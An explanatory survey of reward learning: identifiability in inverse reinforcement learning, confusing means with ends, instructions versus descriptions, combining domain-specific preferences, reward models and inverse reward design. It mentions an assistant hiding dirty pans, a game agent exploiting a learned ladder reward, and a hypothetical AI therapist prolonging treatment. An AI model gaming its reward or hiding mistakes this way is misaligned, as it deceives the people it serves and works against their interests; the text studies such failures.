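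Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem that measures how much freedom a single environment leaves. They assume that a person maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus for varying her actions, with a weight λ on the bonus. She then takes better actions more often, but not always. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that gives a number to each state. There is exactly one reward function for which π is the best policy and v is the long-run value, bonus included:

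r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

The person's conduct does not determine v. In a house with 100 states, 100 numbers therefore remain free, even if an observer knows exactly how she would act in every state. The theorem is about behaviour, but it also applies to declarations of what to do. If Ruth stated how often she would choose each action in every situation in house A, she would have declared π and left v undetermined.

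### What more environments can settle

Suppose Ruth now tells the assistant to take the coin in house B. A key on its own must then be worth no more than 1 to her, which rules out R_key. But a key worth 0.5 and food worth 3 would fit both instructions, so the assistant still can't conclude that the food is worth 5. If it could also vary the coin's value, it could find the value of the key from house B and the combined value of the key and food from house A.

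Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can experiment like this. No experiment can determine the zero and unit of the rewards or rule out that the person is indifferent to everything. They call this ambiguity *representational* unidentifiability, consider it harmless, and set it aside at the start.

Amin and Singh use the term *experimental unidentifiability* for the uncertainty about a person's reward function that observing her in other environments can remove. Each environment, together with her best policy in it, gives a set of linear inequalities that her reward function must satisfy. A second environment adds more inequalities, which can only shrink the set of candidates. Amin and Singh prove that if the learner can choose any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions, a small, logarithmic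 number of environments is enough to remove all experimental unidentifiability. If it must choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment at each turn is within logarithmic factors of the best strategy. Both results assume that the person acts optimally and that the learner knows how each environment works.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the person's reward has two parts. One part, such as her concern for her health or for other people, is hidden from the learner and stays the same in every task. The learner knows the other part, which is specific to the task. For example, a car might earn a known reward for parking, while the hidden part depends on whether it has boxed in the neighbours.

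If the learner chooses the tasks, it can find the hidden part by a series of yes-or-no tests. Suppose Ruth's hidden reward for an open window lies between −1 and 1. The learner gives her a choice between leaving the window open and moving to a reference state worth 0, and adds a known reward R for leaving it open. If she leaves it open, her hidden reward for the open window must be at least −R. Each test can halve the range, so seven tests locate the hidden reward to within 0.01. One demonstration shows her choice in every state, so the learner can run this search on all states at once. It needs O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations for an error of at most ε, however many states there are. The known rewards also set the unit of measurement, so only a constant remains undetermined.

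Nobody can rearrange Ruth's life this freely. When the tasks come from outside, the learner may never identify her reward function, because the same task might come up every day, though it could then do well by copying her first demonstration. Amin and colleagues therefore count the learner's mistakes. In each task the learner proposes a policy, and it makes a mistake if the policy's expected reward is more than ε below the best possible. The person then demonstrates what she wanted. The learner keeps the candidate reward functions inside an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each of d unknown numbers, and acts on the one at the centre. After each mistake it discards the half of the ellipsoid that the demonstration contradicts and draws a new ellipsoid around the rest.

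With this method, the total number of mistakes is at most O(d² log(d/ε)), even if an adversary picks an endless sequence of tasks. That can still be many mistakes. Each one is guaranteed to shrink the ellipsoid's volume only by a factor of e^(−1/(2(d+1))), so with ten unknown numbers it might take 16 mistakes to halve it. The person also has to notice each mistake. Amin and colleagues suggest that a loss she doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as one, but this is hard to accept if she didn't notice because the assistant hid the problem, for example by putting dirty pans in a cupboard.

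Rolland and colleagues ask when two environments are enough. They consider two experts who share a reward function but act in environments with different dynamics or discount factors. The two could equally be Ruth in house A and Ruth in house B. The formula above expresses her reward function through an unknown v¹ in one house and an unknown v² in the other. Because the reward function is the same, the two expressions must agree for every state and action, which gives a system of linear equations. With |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns. For each action a, the coefficients form a block of rows

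( I − γ₁T¹_a   I − γ₂T²_a )

where I is the identity matrix and T¹_a and T²_a contain the transition probabilities in the two houses. The *rank* of the full matrix is the number of equations that are independent of one another. Adding a constant to every reward never changes a policy, so one unknown always remains free. Rolland and colleagues prove that the data determine the reward function up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. A designer can check this before asking Ruth anything, because the matrix contains only facts about the houses.

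The learner can infer so much from two environments here because of the assumption about how people choose. With λ = 1, a person with R_food takes the key about 55 times as often as the coin in house A, and takes the key 27 percent of the time in house B. These frequencies show how strongly she prefers one to the other, which a single best choice does not. The result therefore depends on the assumed error model being right, which the learner can't confirm from her choices.

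With three environments, the required rank is 3|S| − 1. Two experts in the same environment can be enough if one is more patient than the other. Knowing that the reward is a weighted sum of a few given features also helps, because there are fewer numbers to find. But if the state includes something that changes regardless of what anyone does, no number of such environments identifies the reward function. Ruth may love rainy evenings, but since the assistant can't bring rain, her love of them affects no instruction she gives it. It could affect her instructions if the assistant started booking her holidays, because the assistant could then choose somewhere rainy.

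For this reason, Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which data from two environments determine the best policy in a third without identifying the reward function. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) has a similarly practical aim. The learner assigns probabilities to reward functions, looks for the environment in which its best available policy has the highest expected regret, and asks for a demonstration there.

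If R_food and R_key are equally likely, expected regret in house A is 0, since taking the key is best under both. In house B, taking the key loses 1 if R_food is correct, so its expected regret is 0.5. Taking the coin loses 4 if R_key is correct, so its expected regret is 2. The lower of these, 0.5, is greater than house A's 0, so the method selects house B. A version of house B with a coin worth 2.5 would rank higher still, because either choice there has an expected regret of 1.25.

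Kleine Buening and colleagues demonstrate the method on mazes with three goals and some lava squares. In a single maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so watching her there repeatedly never reveals the other two. After seeing one route in each of three mazes that the method selected, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava. If the highest regret falls to zero, the average of the remaining reward functions is guaranteed to yield a best policy in every environment the learner could have selected, but the guarantee doesn't cover other environments.

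Later work has extended the theory to rewards that change over time. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) describe every such reward function that fits a given policy. More reward functions fit than when rewards are fixed, because v can differ at each step. Shehab and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find one with the fewest changes, but a person's wishes may change more often than is needed to explain her behaviour. In their survey of August 2026, Rawat and Rust still list identification among the basic problems facing both economists and machine-learning researchers who infer preferences from behaviour.

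### Mistaking a means for an end

R_key treats the key as an end in itself because it mistakenly records the key's long-run value in house A as a reward. This error is harmless until the assistant reaches house B. However, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a much smaller error of the same kind can ruin a policy even in the environment where the learner made the error.

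Their example has three states, which we can picture as kinds of day in Ruth's house. An ordinary day is worth 0, a day of preparing for a party is worth −1 because of the noise and clutter, and the day of the party is worth M. On an ordinary day, the assistant can try to arrange a party. If it succeeds, which happens with probability ε, the next day is spent preparing. On a day of preparation, the assistant can choose to hold the party the next day or keep preparing. After the party, the next day is ordinary again.

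Let ε be 1/15 and M be 20. If the assistant always tries for a party and holds it promptly, an average cycle has 15 ordinary days, one day of preparation and one party. That earns 19 in 17 days, or about 1.12 a day, which is the best possible. The worst policy is to prepare forever, which earns −1 a day.

Suppose the learner has given preparation a reward of 1.3 because it leads to something good, and has everything else right. Under these rewards, the policy that is actually best earns 21.3 in 17 days, or 1.25 a day, while endless preparation earns 1.3 a day, so the learner never holds the party.

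Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by a number β between 0 and 1. A learned reward function r̂ has this degree of confusion if, after a change of unit and zero point, it equals

(1 − β) · r + β · V

where V is the long-run value of each state under the best policy. In the party example, a β of about 0.13 is already enough to produce endless preparation. The proof by Marklund and colleagues, in an extended version of the paper, shows that any β above zero can do the same if ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². With β = 0.1, this requires a success rate below 1 in 30 and a party worth more than 900. For example, if the success rate is 1 in 40 and the party is worth 1,000, the learner gets −1 a day when it could have had about 23.8. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the first example meets neither of them.

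A potential function also moves reward to earlier steps, but it doesn't cause this problem. An assistant that stays in the same state gains and loses the same potential, so it gets no extra reward by staying there (apart from the effect of discounting, which the formula allows for). The confused learner, by contrast, adds the value of preparation every day and never subtracts it.

Ordinary reward learning can produce this confusion. Suppose that when Ruth compares two clips, she adds up the rewards in each and also adds the long-run value of its final state, but the learner assumes that she only adds up the rewards. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward function is V plus a constant, which is complete confusion (β = 1). In the party example with ε = 1/15, the assistant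 will then prepare forever if a party is worth more than about 1.08. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and long-run value.

Something like this has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on human comparisons climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned function rewarded it for going up the ladder, and the agent could collect that reward indefinitely, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its learned function rewards it when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, which is a normal early step in treatment. A cured patient no longer needs therapy and brings the AI no more reward, so the AI might keep asking for one-minute efforts.

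In both cases, as in the party example, the thing that matters most can happen only rarely, or once, while a step towards it is easy to repeat. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that confusion in real systems will seldom fit their formula exactly. It is still unknown how often such confusion does serious damage in practice. Van Roy describes a possible remedy, which is to assume that people's choices reflect both reward and anticipated value, and to learn the two as separate functions.

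### Instructions and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of declaration. An *instruction* names an action, such as going left, while a *description* says how good a feature is, as in "red ones are good". "Take the key" is an instruction for house A. Ruth could instead have told the assistant "food is good", which describes her reward function and would have sent it to the coin in house B.

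Their setting is a mushroom hunt. There are nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three patterns, and a mushroom's reward is the sum of the points for its colour and its pattern. A guide who knows the points gives a tourist one piece of advice. The tourist then visits one or more patches, each with three kinds of mushroom, and picks one mushroom in each. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. If H is the total number of patches, called the *horizon*, the advice is worth

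(1/H) × expected reward in the first patch + (1 − 1/H) × expected reward in an unknown patch

With one patch, only the visible mushrooms count. With four, the unknown patches have three quarters of the weight.

An instruction to pick the spotted red mushroom helps only in the third of possible patches that contain one. In the others, the tourist picks at random. A description of green mushrooms helps in the three quarters of patches where some mushrooms are green and others aren't. In simulations over all 84 possible starting patches, instructions did better when the horizon was short. For a single patch, they achieved the highest possible average reward, 1.75. Descriptions came close, because a single feature is often enough to pick out the best of only three mushrooms. At longer horizons, descriptions did better. In one simulation, the guide directed the tourist to the spotted red mushroom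 at short horizons but described green mushrooms at long ones, even though the first patch contained no green mushrooms.

Sumers and colleagues then asked people to act as guides. After exclusions, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists, who had one, two or four patches to visit. Participants favoured instructions for tourists with one patch and descriptions for the rest, and 96 of the 99 used both. They received no feedback on how the tourists did, so their choices reflected their own ideas about how to help.

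A listener can use this pattern to learn more than the advice literally contains. If a guide gives a description, she probably expects it to be useful later, but if she gives an instruction, she probably has only the present patch in mind, and the listener should be cautious about applying it elsewhere. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that infers the horizon and the reward function together. Using the participants' advice, it earned an average of 0.94 per unknown patch, compared with 0.79 for one that took the advice literally. It also did slightly better than a listener that knew the true horizon (0.93), probably because people didn't follow the model exactly. Listeners that assumed a fixed horizon did worse.

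The participants also tended to tell the truth when exaggerating would have worked better. A guide who wants the tourist to pick spotted mushrooms does best to say they are worth 2 points even if they are worth 1, but people regularly gave the true figure. This helps a learner that treats descriptions as evidence.

Descriptions were easier to use in the experiment than they would be in Ruth's house. The researchers had taught participants the points, and each piece of advice used features that the listener already understood. (A later section covers new situations in which the concepts themselves fail.) Each choice also ended with picking a mushroom, so participants could not mistake a means for an end. In house A, Ruth could just as naturally have said "keys are good". That description is true in house A, but an assistant that applied it everywhere would collect useless keys in every house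 like B. Because a description applies to more situations than an instruction does, any confusion in it also affects more situations.

Sumers and colleagues expect that longer sequences of actions will require other kinds of statement, including statements about what leads to what. "The key opens the pantry" is one example. If Ruth had added it to "food is good", the assistant would have known why she wanted the key before it saw house B.

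## Combining preferences that differ from domain to domain

A single reward function fitted both house A and house B, but what Ruth wants can seem to change when she moves from one domain to another. Suppose the assistant drafts her messages. She wants a blunt reply to a colleague who sent her a report full of mistakes, but a tactful one to her sister, who sent her a first novel with just as many. A reward function that scores only the wording of a message cannot rank the blunt version higher for the colleague and lower for the sister.

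A designer can handle this by making the context in which Ruth sends the message an input to the reward function. Alternatively, the designer can learn one reward function for work and another for family life, and add a rule for combining them when an action affects both.

### Context as an input

A reward function R(c, y) scores message y in context c. Suppose the blunt message scores 2 points higher than the tactful one at work and 4 points lower at home. One function can give both results because context is one of its inputs, so the two preferences don't conflict. Ruth may even want the same things in both places, such as getting mistakes fixed and not hurting anyone. She may be blunt at work because her colleague has to correct the report by Friday, and tactful at home because her sister has only asked whether Ruth enjoyed the book.

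The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement basic if it is meant to hold in every conceivable situation. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use his distinction to argue that many, perhaps most, of the comparisons people make between language models' answers are not basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. This could help explain why people who compare the same two answers agree only about 65 percent of the time.

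Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples to test whether models can use context. Every preference in these examples reverses in some other context. In one, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better answer covers vitamins and history if the essay is for a nutrition class, but sales if it is for a business competition.

Without the context, every model was right about half the time, which the examples were designed to ensure. With a one-sentence criterion as context, existing models were right 68 to 93 percent of the time, and a model the researchers trained on similar examples reached 98.5 percent. These examples are synthetic and fairly easy. On context-dependent examples from another source, the trained model reached 79 percent, and no other model exceeded 69 percent.

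The context had little effect on some models' ratings. When told to give higher ratings to worse answers, a small version of Llama 3 still rated the better answer higher in about 86 percent of cases on one test. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 31 percent.

The cost of this approach is that the learner has to identify the context. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two messages and Δ̂ the learner's estimate of it. If the true context is c and the learner takes it to be ĉ, Pitis and colleagues show that

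|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

|Δ_c − Δ̂_c| is the learner's error when it has the right context, and mistaking the context can add at most |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|. Suppose the assistant has learned Ruth's preferences perfectly in both contexts but mistakes her sister for a colleague. It then estimates that the blunt message is better by 2 when it is actually worse by 4, an error of 6.

If the assistant is unsure who the recipient is, it can average over the possibilities. If the probability that the recipient is a colleague is 0.8, the blunt message leads by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If the probability is 0.6, the blunt message trails by 0.4.

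The learner must also know which features of the context matter. A blunt reply might be fine in private but cruel with the whole team copied in, and Ruth's sister might one day join the firm. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 contexts, and Ruth will have made statements about only a few of them.

Adding features doesn't necessarily help. Pitis and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the context states which answer the person prefers. Predicting her preference is then trivial, but working out the context is as hard as the original problem. They conjecture that there are useful intermediate cases, where one context settles many comparisons. In one test, they wrote profiles of five imaginary users and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each would. Their trained model matched 53 percent of these choices without a profile and 80 percent with the true one. With a profile inferred from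 32 of a user's choices, it matched 76 percent.

### The scale problem

The alternative is to learn a reward function for each domain and combine them. Suppose the assistant has learned Ruth's preferences about health and about money perfectly. R_health gives 1 for a healthy week, 0 for a week with flu, and values in between for other illnesses. R_money gives 1 for every pound she has. A vaccine that is certain to prevent the flu costs £50. If the assistant adds the two functions, buying the vaccine changes the total by 1 − 50 = −49, so the assistant doesn't buy it.

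But Ruth's choices about health determine R_health only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, and the unit affects the sum, as it did when the designer rescaled R_cook. If a healthy week counted as 100, buying the vaccine would change the total by 100 − 50 = 50. The assistant cannot learn which unit to use from any choice between two treatments or between two savings accounts.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi explains why a weighted sum is a natural way to combine the two. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies it both to several people and to the competing interests of one person. Suppose Ruth's preferences about health, her preferences about money and her overall preferences all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Suppose also that she is indifferent overall whenever she is indifferent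 as regards both health and money, a condition called *Pareto indifference*. Her overall utility must then have the form

w_health · R_health + w_money · R_money + constant

The theorem leaves the weights open.

A declaration that crosses domains can supply the weights. If Ruth says "I would pay £200 to avoid this flu", and £200 is the most she would pay, then w_health × 1 = w_money × 200. The assistant now knows that it should buy the vaccine, and it can also put a price on everything else in the health domain. If R_health gives 0.9 for a week with a cold, avoiding the cold is worth 0.1 × 200 = £20. An error in her figure would make all these prices wrong by the same factor, for example if she said £200 because she had just been looking at a £200 coat.

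In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) study a learner that infers such weights from many noisy comparisons. They assume people make more mistakes when two options are close in weighted value, as in the total-reward model described earlier. They state that the learner can recover the weights if the differences between options span all the objectives, though they only sketch the proofs.

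Comparisons that never cross domains can meet this condition. Suppose Ruth picks the healthier of two equally priced meals 88 percent of the time, and the cheaper of two identical kettles 73 percent of the time. The error model converts these frequencies to leads of 2 and 1, so the learner infers that the difference in health matters twice as much to her as the difference in price. This exchange rate depends on the assumption that Ruth is equally error-prone in both domains. That seems doubtful, because a kettle's price is printed on it, while she has to judge for herself how a meal affects her health. Her statement about the £200 doesn't depend on this assumption.

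It does depend on R_money being linear in Ruth's savings. Suppose her choices between financial gambles show that R_money is really the square root of her savings. If she had £10,000 when she named her price, paying £200 would have lowered R_money by √10,000 − √9,800, or about 1.005, so avoiding the flu is worth that much reward to her. If her savings later fall to £1,000, she loses the same amount of reward by paying about £63. An assistant that still treats £200 as the price of avoiding the flu will overspend. The learner can correct for this if its data include her savings at the time she named her price.

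A weighted sum fails altogether when the domains interact. Suppose being ill is much worse for Ruth when she has no savings, because she can't pay for help at home. Her overall utilities are:

| | With savings | Without savings |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 10 | 6 |
| Ill | 8 | 0 |

Suppose Ruth is offered two gambles, each decided by a coin toss. In gamble A, she is either well with savings or ill without them, which averages 5. In gamble B, she is either well without savings or ill with them, which averages 7. Both gambles give her an even chance of being well and an even chance of having savings, so R_health scores them equally and so does R_money. Every weighted sum of R_health and R_money therefore scores them equally. But Ruth prefers B, which violates Pareto indifference.

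A good way to test whether a weighted sum is adequate is to ask Ruth whether she is indifferent between two such gambles. If she isn't, the designer can let the reward for health depend on her savings, which makes money part of the context. The learner then has to learn about health and money together, which takes more declarations, as a later section explains.

### A separate reward function for each environment

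People may find it hard to say in the abstract how much of one thing they would give up for another. Designers usually tune a single reward function for all their training environments, and a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) instead lets them set these trade-offs for one environment at a time, and the learner then finds a common reward function.

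In the new method, the designer writes a separate reward function θ̃ᵢ for each environment Mᵢ, and it only has to produce good behaviour there. The learner treats each of these as evidence of one true reward function θ. It assumes that

P(θ̃ᵢ | θ, Mᵢ) ∝ exp(β · R(ξᵢ; θ))

Here ξᵢ is the path the robot takes in Mᵢ when it maximises θ̃ᵢ, R(ξᵢ; θ) is the true reward for that path, and β is how reliable the designer is. The learner multiplies these probabilities across the environments, combines the product with its prior by Bayes' rule, and plans with the average of the reward functions that remain plausible. The designer's numbers affect the result only through the path they produce, so she can use different units in every environment.

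Suppose Ruth's numbers for the hall make the assistant take three extra steps around a vase. Each extra step costs 1, and the assistant thinks it equally likely that brushing past the vase costs 10 or 2. The detour earns −3 in either case, while the direct path earns −10 or −2. If we count only these two paths and set β to 1, Ruth would choose numbers that lead to the detour with probability

- e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻¹⁰) = 0.999 if brushing past the vase costs 10;
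- e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻²) = 0.27 if it costs 2.

Her choice therefore raises the probability of the higher cost from 0.5 to 0.79. If she makes the same choice in a second room with the same trade-off, the probability rises to 0.93.

In this example, steps are the common unit, as pounds were in the statement about the flu. If one room contains a vase and another contains a person, the learner can compare the two penalties by how many extra steps each is worth. If the rooms had no feature in common, the ratio between the penalties would remain undetermined, like the one between health and money.

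Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people who designed rewards for simple grid worlds, and with 60 others who designed them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants adjusted the rewards with sliders, once for each environment separately and once for all of them together. On average, designing the rewards separately took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Participants' ratings for ease of use were 84.6 percent higher.

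Some of this improvement could have come from treating rewards as evidence instead of maximising them as written. The researchers therefore applied the same inference to the jointly designed rewards, and the separately designed ones still led to significantly less regret.

In follow-up experiments with grid worlds, separate design took 25.7 percent less time and led to 43.6 percent less regret on average. It helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two features, the joint task was already easy, and with all five, each separate task was as hard as the joint one. The reduction in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

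Throughout the experiments, the researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. The researchers also generated all the paths in a task from a single reward function. The results therefore don't show whether the rewards Ruth would write for a kitchen and for a hospital ward come from one underlying function.

### Objectives with different time preferences

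Even when two objectives share a unit, they can be hard to combine if they differ in how much they discount the future. Pitis gives an example in which someone can either work or play each day. Suppose this is Ruth, who spends her evenings studying for a qualification or playing cards. An evening of cards is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, so she cares half as much about tomorrow's game as about tonight's. An evening of study is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. If we add up the discounted rewards, the plans compare as follows:

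| Plan | From cards | From study | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards every evening | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Study every evening | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Cards once, then study | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Cards twice, then study | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play cards tonight and start studying tomorrow. But tomorrow Ruth will face the same choice, and the best plan will again be to play cards that night and start studying the next day. An assistant that helps her follow the best plan each evening will lead her to play cards every evening, which is the worst of the four plans.

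To carry out the best plan, the assistant has to remember that Ruth has already had her evening of cards. A *Markov* reward function depends only on the current state and action, and here the state is the same every evening. For any Markov reward function with an ordinary discount factor, some best policy ignores the past, so no such function can rank cards tonight and study every evening after that above all other plans. The chopping boards posed a similar problem because the wish itself referred to an earlier choice. Here both objectives have Markov rewards, and the problem arises only when we combine them.

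Pitis proves that this happens in general. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, Pareto indifference, and *dynamic consistency*, which means that what Ruth wants today for tomorrow is what she will want when tomorrow comes. The rule for combining preferences must work for any set of objectives and give each of them some influence. No rule that produces Markov rewards can meet all these requirements when the discount factors differ.

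To see why, suppose Ruth is indifferent between two plans when she considers only cards. Her combined preference between them then depends only on study, so it must discount the future by the factor for study, 0.9. If two plans are equally good for study, her combined preference must use the factor for cards, 0.5. No single discount factor can meet both requirements. If both objectives had the same discount factor, a Markov reward function would be enough.

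Pitis avoids the contradiction by letting the weights depend on the past. After each evening, the assistant multiplies the weight of each objective by its discount factor. Both weights start at 1, so on the second evening they are 0.5 for cards and 0.9 for study. Playing cards again and then studying is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, while studying from now on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. The assistant therefore keeps to the plan, and it stores only one extra number for each objective.

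This solution lets Ruth's preferences on the first evening override her preferences on all later evenings. After ten evenings, the weight of cards relative to study has fallen to (0.5/0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.3 percent, of its initial value. If she has meanwhile come to value an occasional game, the assistant will still hold her to the old plan.

As a compromise, Pitis proposes *historical discounting*, which gradually replaces Ruth's old weights with her current ones. In an example where the person comes to value occasional play, one setting produces a plan of one day of play, 14 days of work and then a day of play every ten days. Judged by the person's preferences on the first day, this plan is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for working forever after one day of play. How quickly the old weights should fade depends on how far Ruth's earlier preferences may constrain her later choices, which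 the theorem doesn't determine.

### Reward models across domains

Developers of language models face the problem of multiple domains whenever they train a *reward model*, a learned reward function that scores a language model's answers. One reward model may have to score poems, proofs and medical advice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as compressing many dimensions of reward into a single number.

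Reward models do better in some domains than in others. *RMGAP* (2026) tested whether they could pick the preferred answer from several. Models that output a single score succeeded in 56 percent of cases for chat, 53 for safety, 45 for writing and 42 for reasoning. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with people's choices between two answers. A public model predicted the choice in 71 percent of 120 mathematics pairs and 57 percent of 195 coding pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. A proprietary model reached 88 and 74 percent.

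A reward model that does well on questions with correct answers may not do well on matters of taste. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compared seven reward models whose accuracy ranged from 59 to 84 percent on a benchmark that mostly tests correctness. On everyday subjective questions, they all scored between 60 and 69 percent. This may be partly because people agree only 70 to 80 percent of the time.

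*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested how well reward models predict preferences about writing after differences in objective quality are removed. Standard reward models were right 52.7 percent of the time, and individual models' accuracy ranged from 18 to 92 percent depending on the genre. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first averaged 82 percent, so the standard models' poor results don't mean these preferences are unpredictable.

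A reward model can score well in its training domain without having learned anything that applies elsewhere. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) therefore distinguishes between testing a model on new comparisons from its training domain and testing it in domains where it has had no training.

Studies of what happens when training in one domain affects another have mixed results. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, added one domain after another to a reward model's training and measured its accuracy, in percent, on all three:

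| Training domains | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Mathematics | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

Training in mathematics improved the model's judgement of code but made its judgement of safety worse. Adding training in code and then safety lowered its mathematics score by almost 4 points. These losses are moderate, and other work has found only gains. In *CodeScaler* (2026), a reward model trained only on code scored higher than the existing SkyworkRM-8B on code (76.9 against 73.6), chat (83.0 against 80.6) and mathematics (79.9 against 75.0).

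Faults can spread between domains too. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model trained on 1,000 pairs of medical answers scored the harmful answer higher in 99 percent of medical test pairs, 97 percent of legal pairs, 83 percent of financial pairs and all the pairs about home safety. Relationships were the only domain where it was close to even, at 55 percent. This is a reason to keep a separate reward function for each domain, since an error in Ruth's medical reward function would then do less damage to her finances.

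Some researchers try to make reward models less sensitive to domain. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train on preferences from one domain while making the model represent that domain and a new one more similarly. This raised accuracy from 62.1 to 66.1 percent when the new domain was another language, and from 67.1 to 70.3 percent when it was noisier text. The method suits cases in which people want the same thing in both domains. It would be wrong for Ruth's messages, because a reward model that represented work and home identically couldn't reverse its rankings from one to the other.

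Su and colleagues instead train a specialist model for each domain and then combine the specialists in one model, the student. The student writes a judgement about two answers, and training makes each word more or less likely depending on whether the specialist for that domain would have been more or less likely than the student to write it. Across four benchmarks and two base models, the student's overall accuracy was 1.5 to 11.5 points higher than that of a model trained on all the domains at once. On a set of 12 tests, it scored about as well as the specialists in mathematics (86.0 against 86.9 percent) and code (73.9 against 74.1), and better in safety (78.6 against 76.4).

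This training ran into a version of the scale problem, because judgements about mathematics were longer, made up 63 percent of the text and so had the most influence on the student. When the researchers gave each domain a fixed share of the influence instead, accuracy rose by 3.4 points in code and 2.5 in safety, and hardly changed in mathematics. They had to choose these shares themselves, because each comparison in the data is between two answers to the same request. A reward model could rank every such pair correctly and still have no way to weigh a better proof against a safer answer.

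Su and colleagues also gave the specialists written criteria for their domains, such as checking each step of a derivation or watching for needless refusals. The student never saw the criteria, but its average accuracy rose by 1.7 points, with the largest gain in safety. Its judgements also became about a quarter longer, so some of the improvement may have come from more checking.

An older method merges the models' parameters directly. *DogeRM* (2024) merged a reward model with language models specialised in mathematics or coding, and the merged model was better at judging responses in those subjects. The paper tested only models with 7 billion parameters, and the method requires all the models to have the same architecture.

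Outside the three training domains, Su and colleagues' student model had less of an advantage. It judged 61.0 percent of chat cases correctly, compared with 59.4 percent for the untrained model and 58.1 percent for the model trained jointly on all domains. On one test of creative writing it beat the jointly trained model by 5.3 points, but on another it lost by 2.8.

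## Declared values in situations the person never considered

Ruth gave numbers to the tiles, rugs and stairs in her house, because the assistant had to cross those when she wrote them. One day the hall floor has a fresh coat of varnish. Ruth hadn't thought about wet varnish, so her reward function has no entry for it. An assistant that takes the function literally will roll straight across and ruin the floor, even though she never decided that this was acceptable.

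### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the same kind of gap. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects only lawns and dirt paths, and writes a reward function for those. If the robot then comes across lava, it may drive in, because the reward function doesn't penalise lava.

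Their remedy is to treat the reward function that Alice wrote, the proxy, as an observation about the one she has in mind. They assume that she is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the environment she wrote it for. (Ratner and colleagues later applied this assumption to several environments at once, as with the vase in Ruth's hall.)

The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, M̃ the environment she had in mind, and φ̃ the average features of the paths that w̃ produces there. The probability that w contains the true weights is then

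P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here β is Alice's reliability as a designer, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. The formula therefore compares how good her proxy's behaviour is under w with how good the behaviour from other proxies would have been.

Suppose Alice's yard has two routes to the target, six steps on dirt or four across the lawn, and each dirt step carries a penalty of 1. With her numbers, the robot takes the dirt route. This makes a high penalty for grass more probable, just as Ruth's detour made a high penalty for brushing past the vase more probable.

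The robot learns nothing about lava from Alice's numbers. Neither route contains any lava, so the formula multiplies its weight by zero, both in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). The robot should therefore give each possible weight for lava the same probability as before. Alice's file may contain a 0 for lava, but any other number would have produced the same behaviour.

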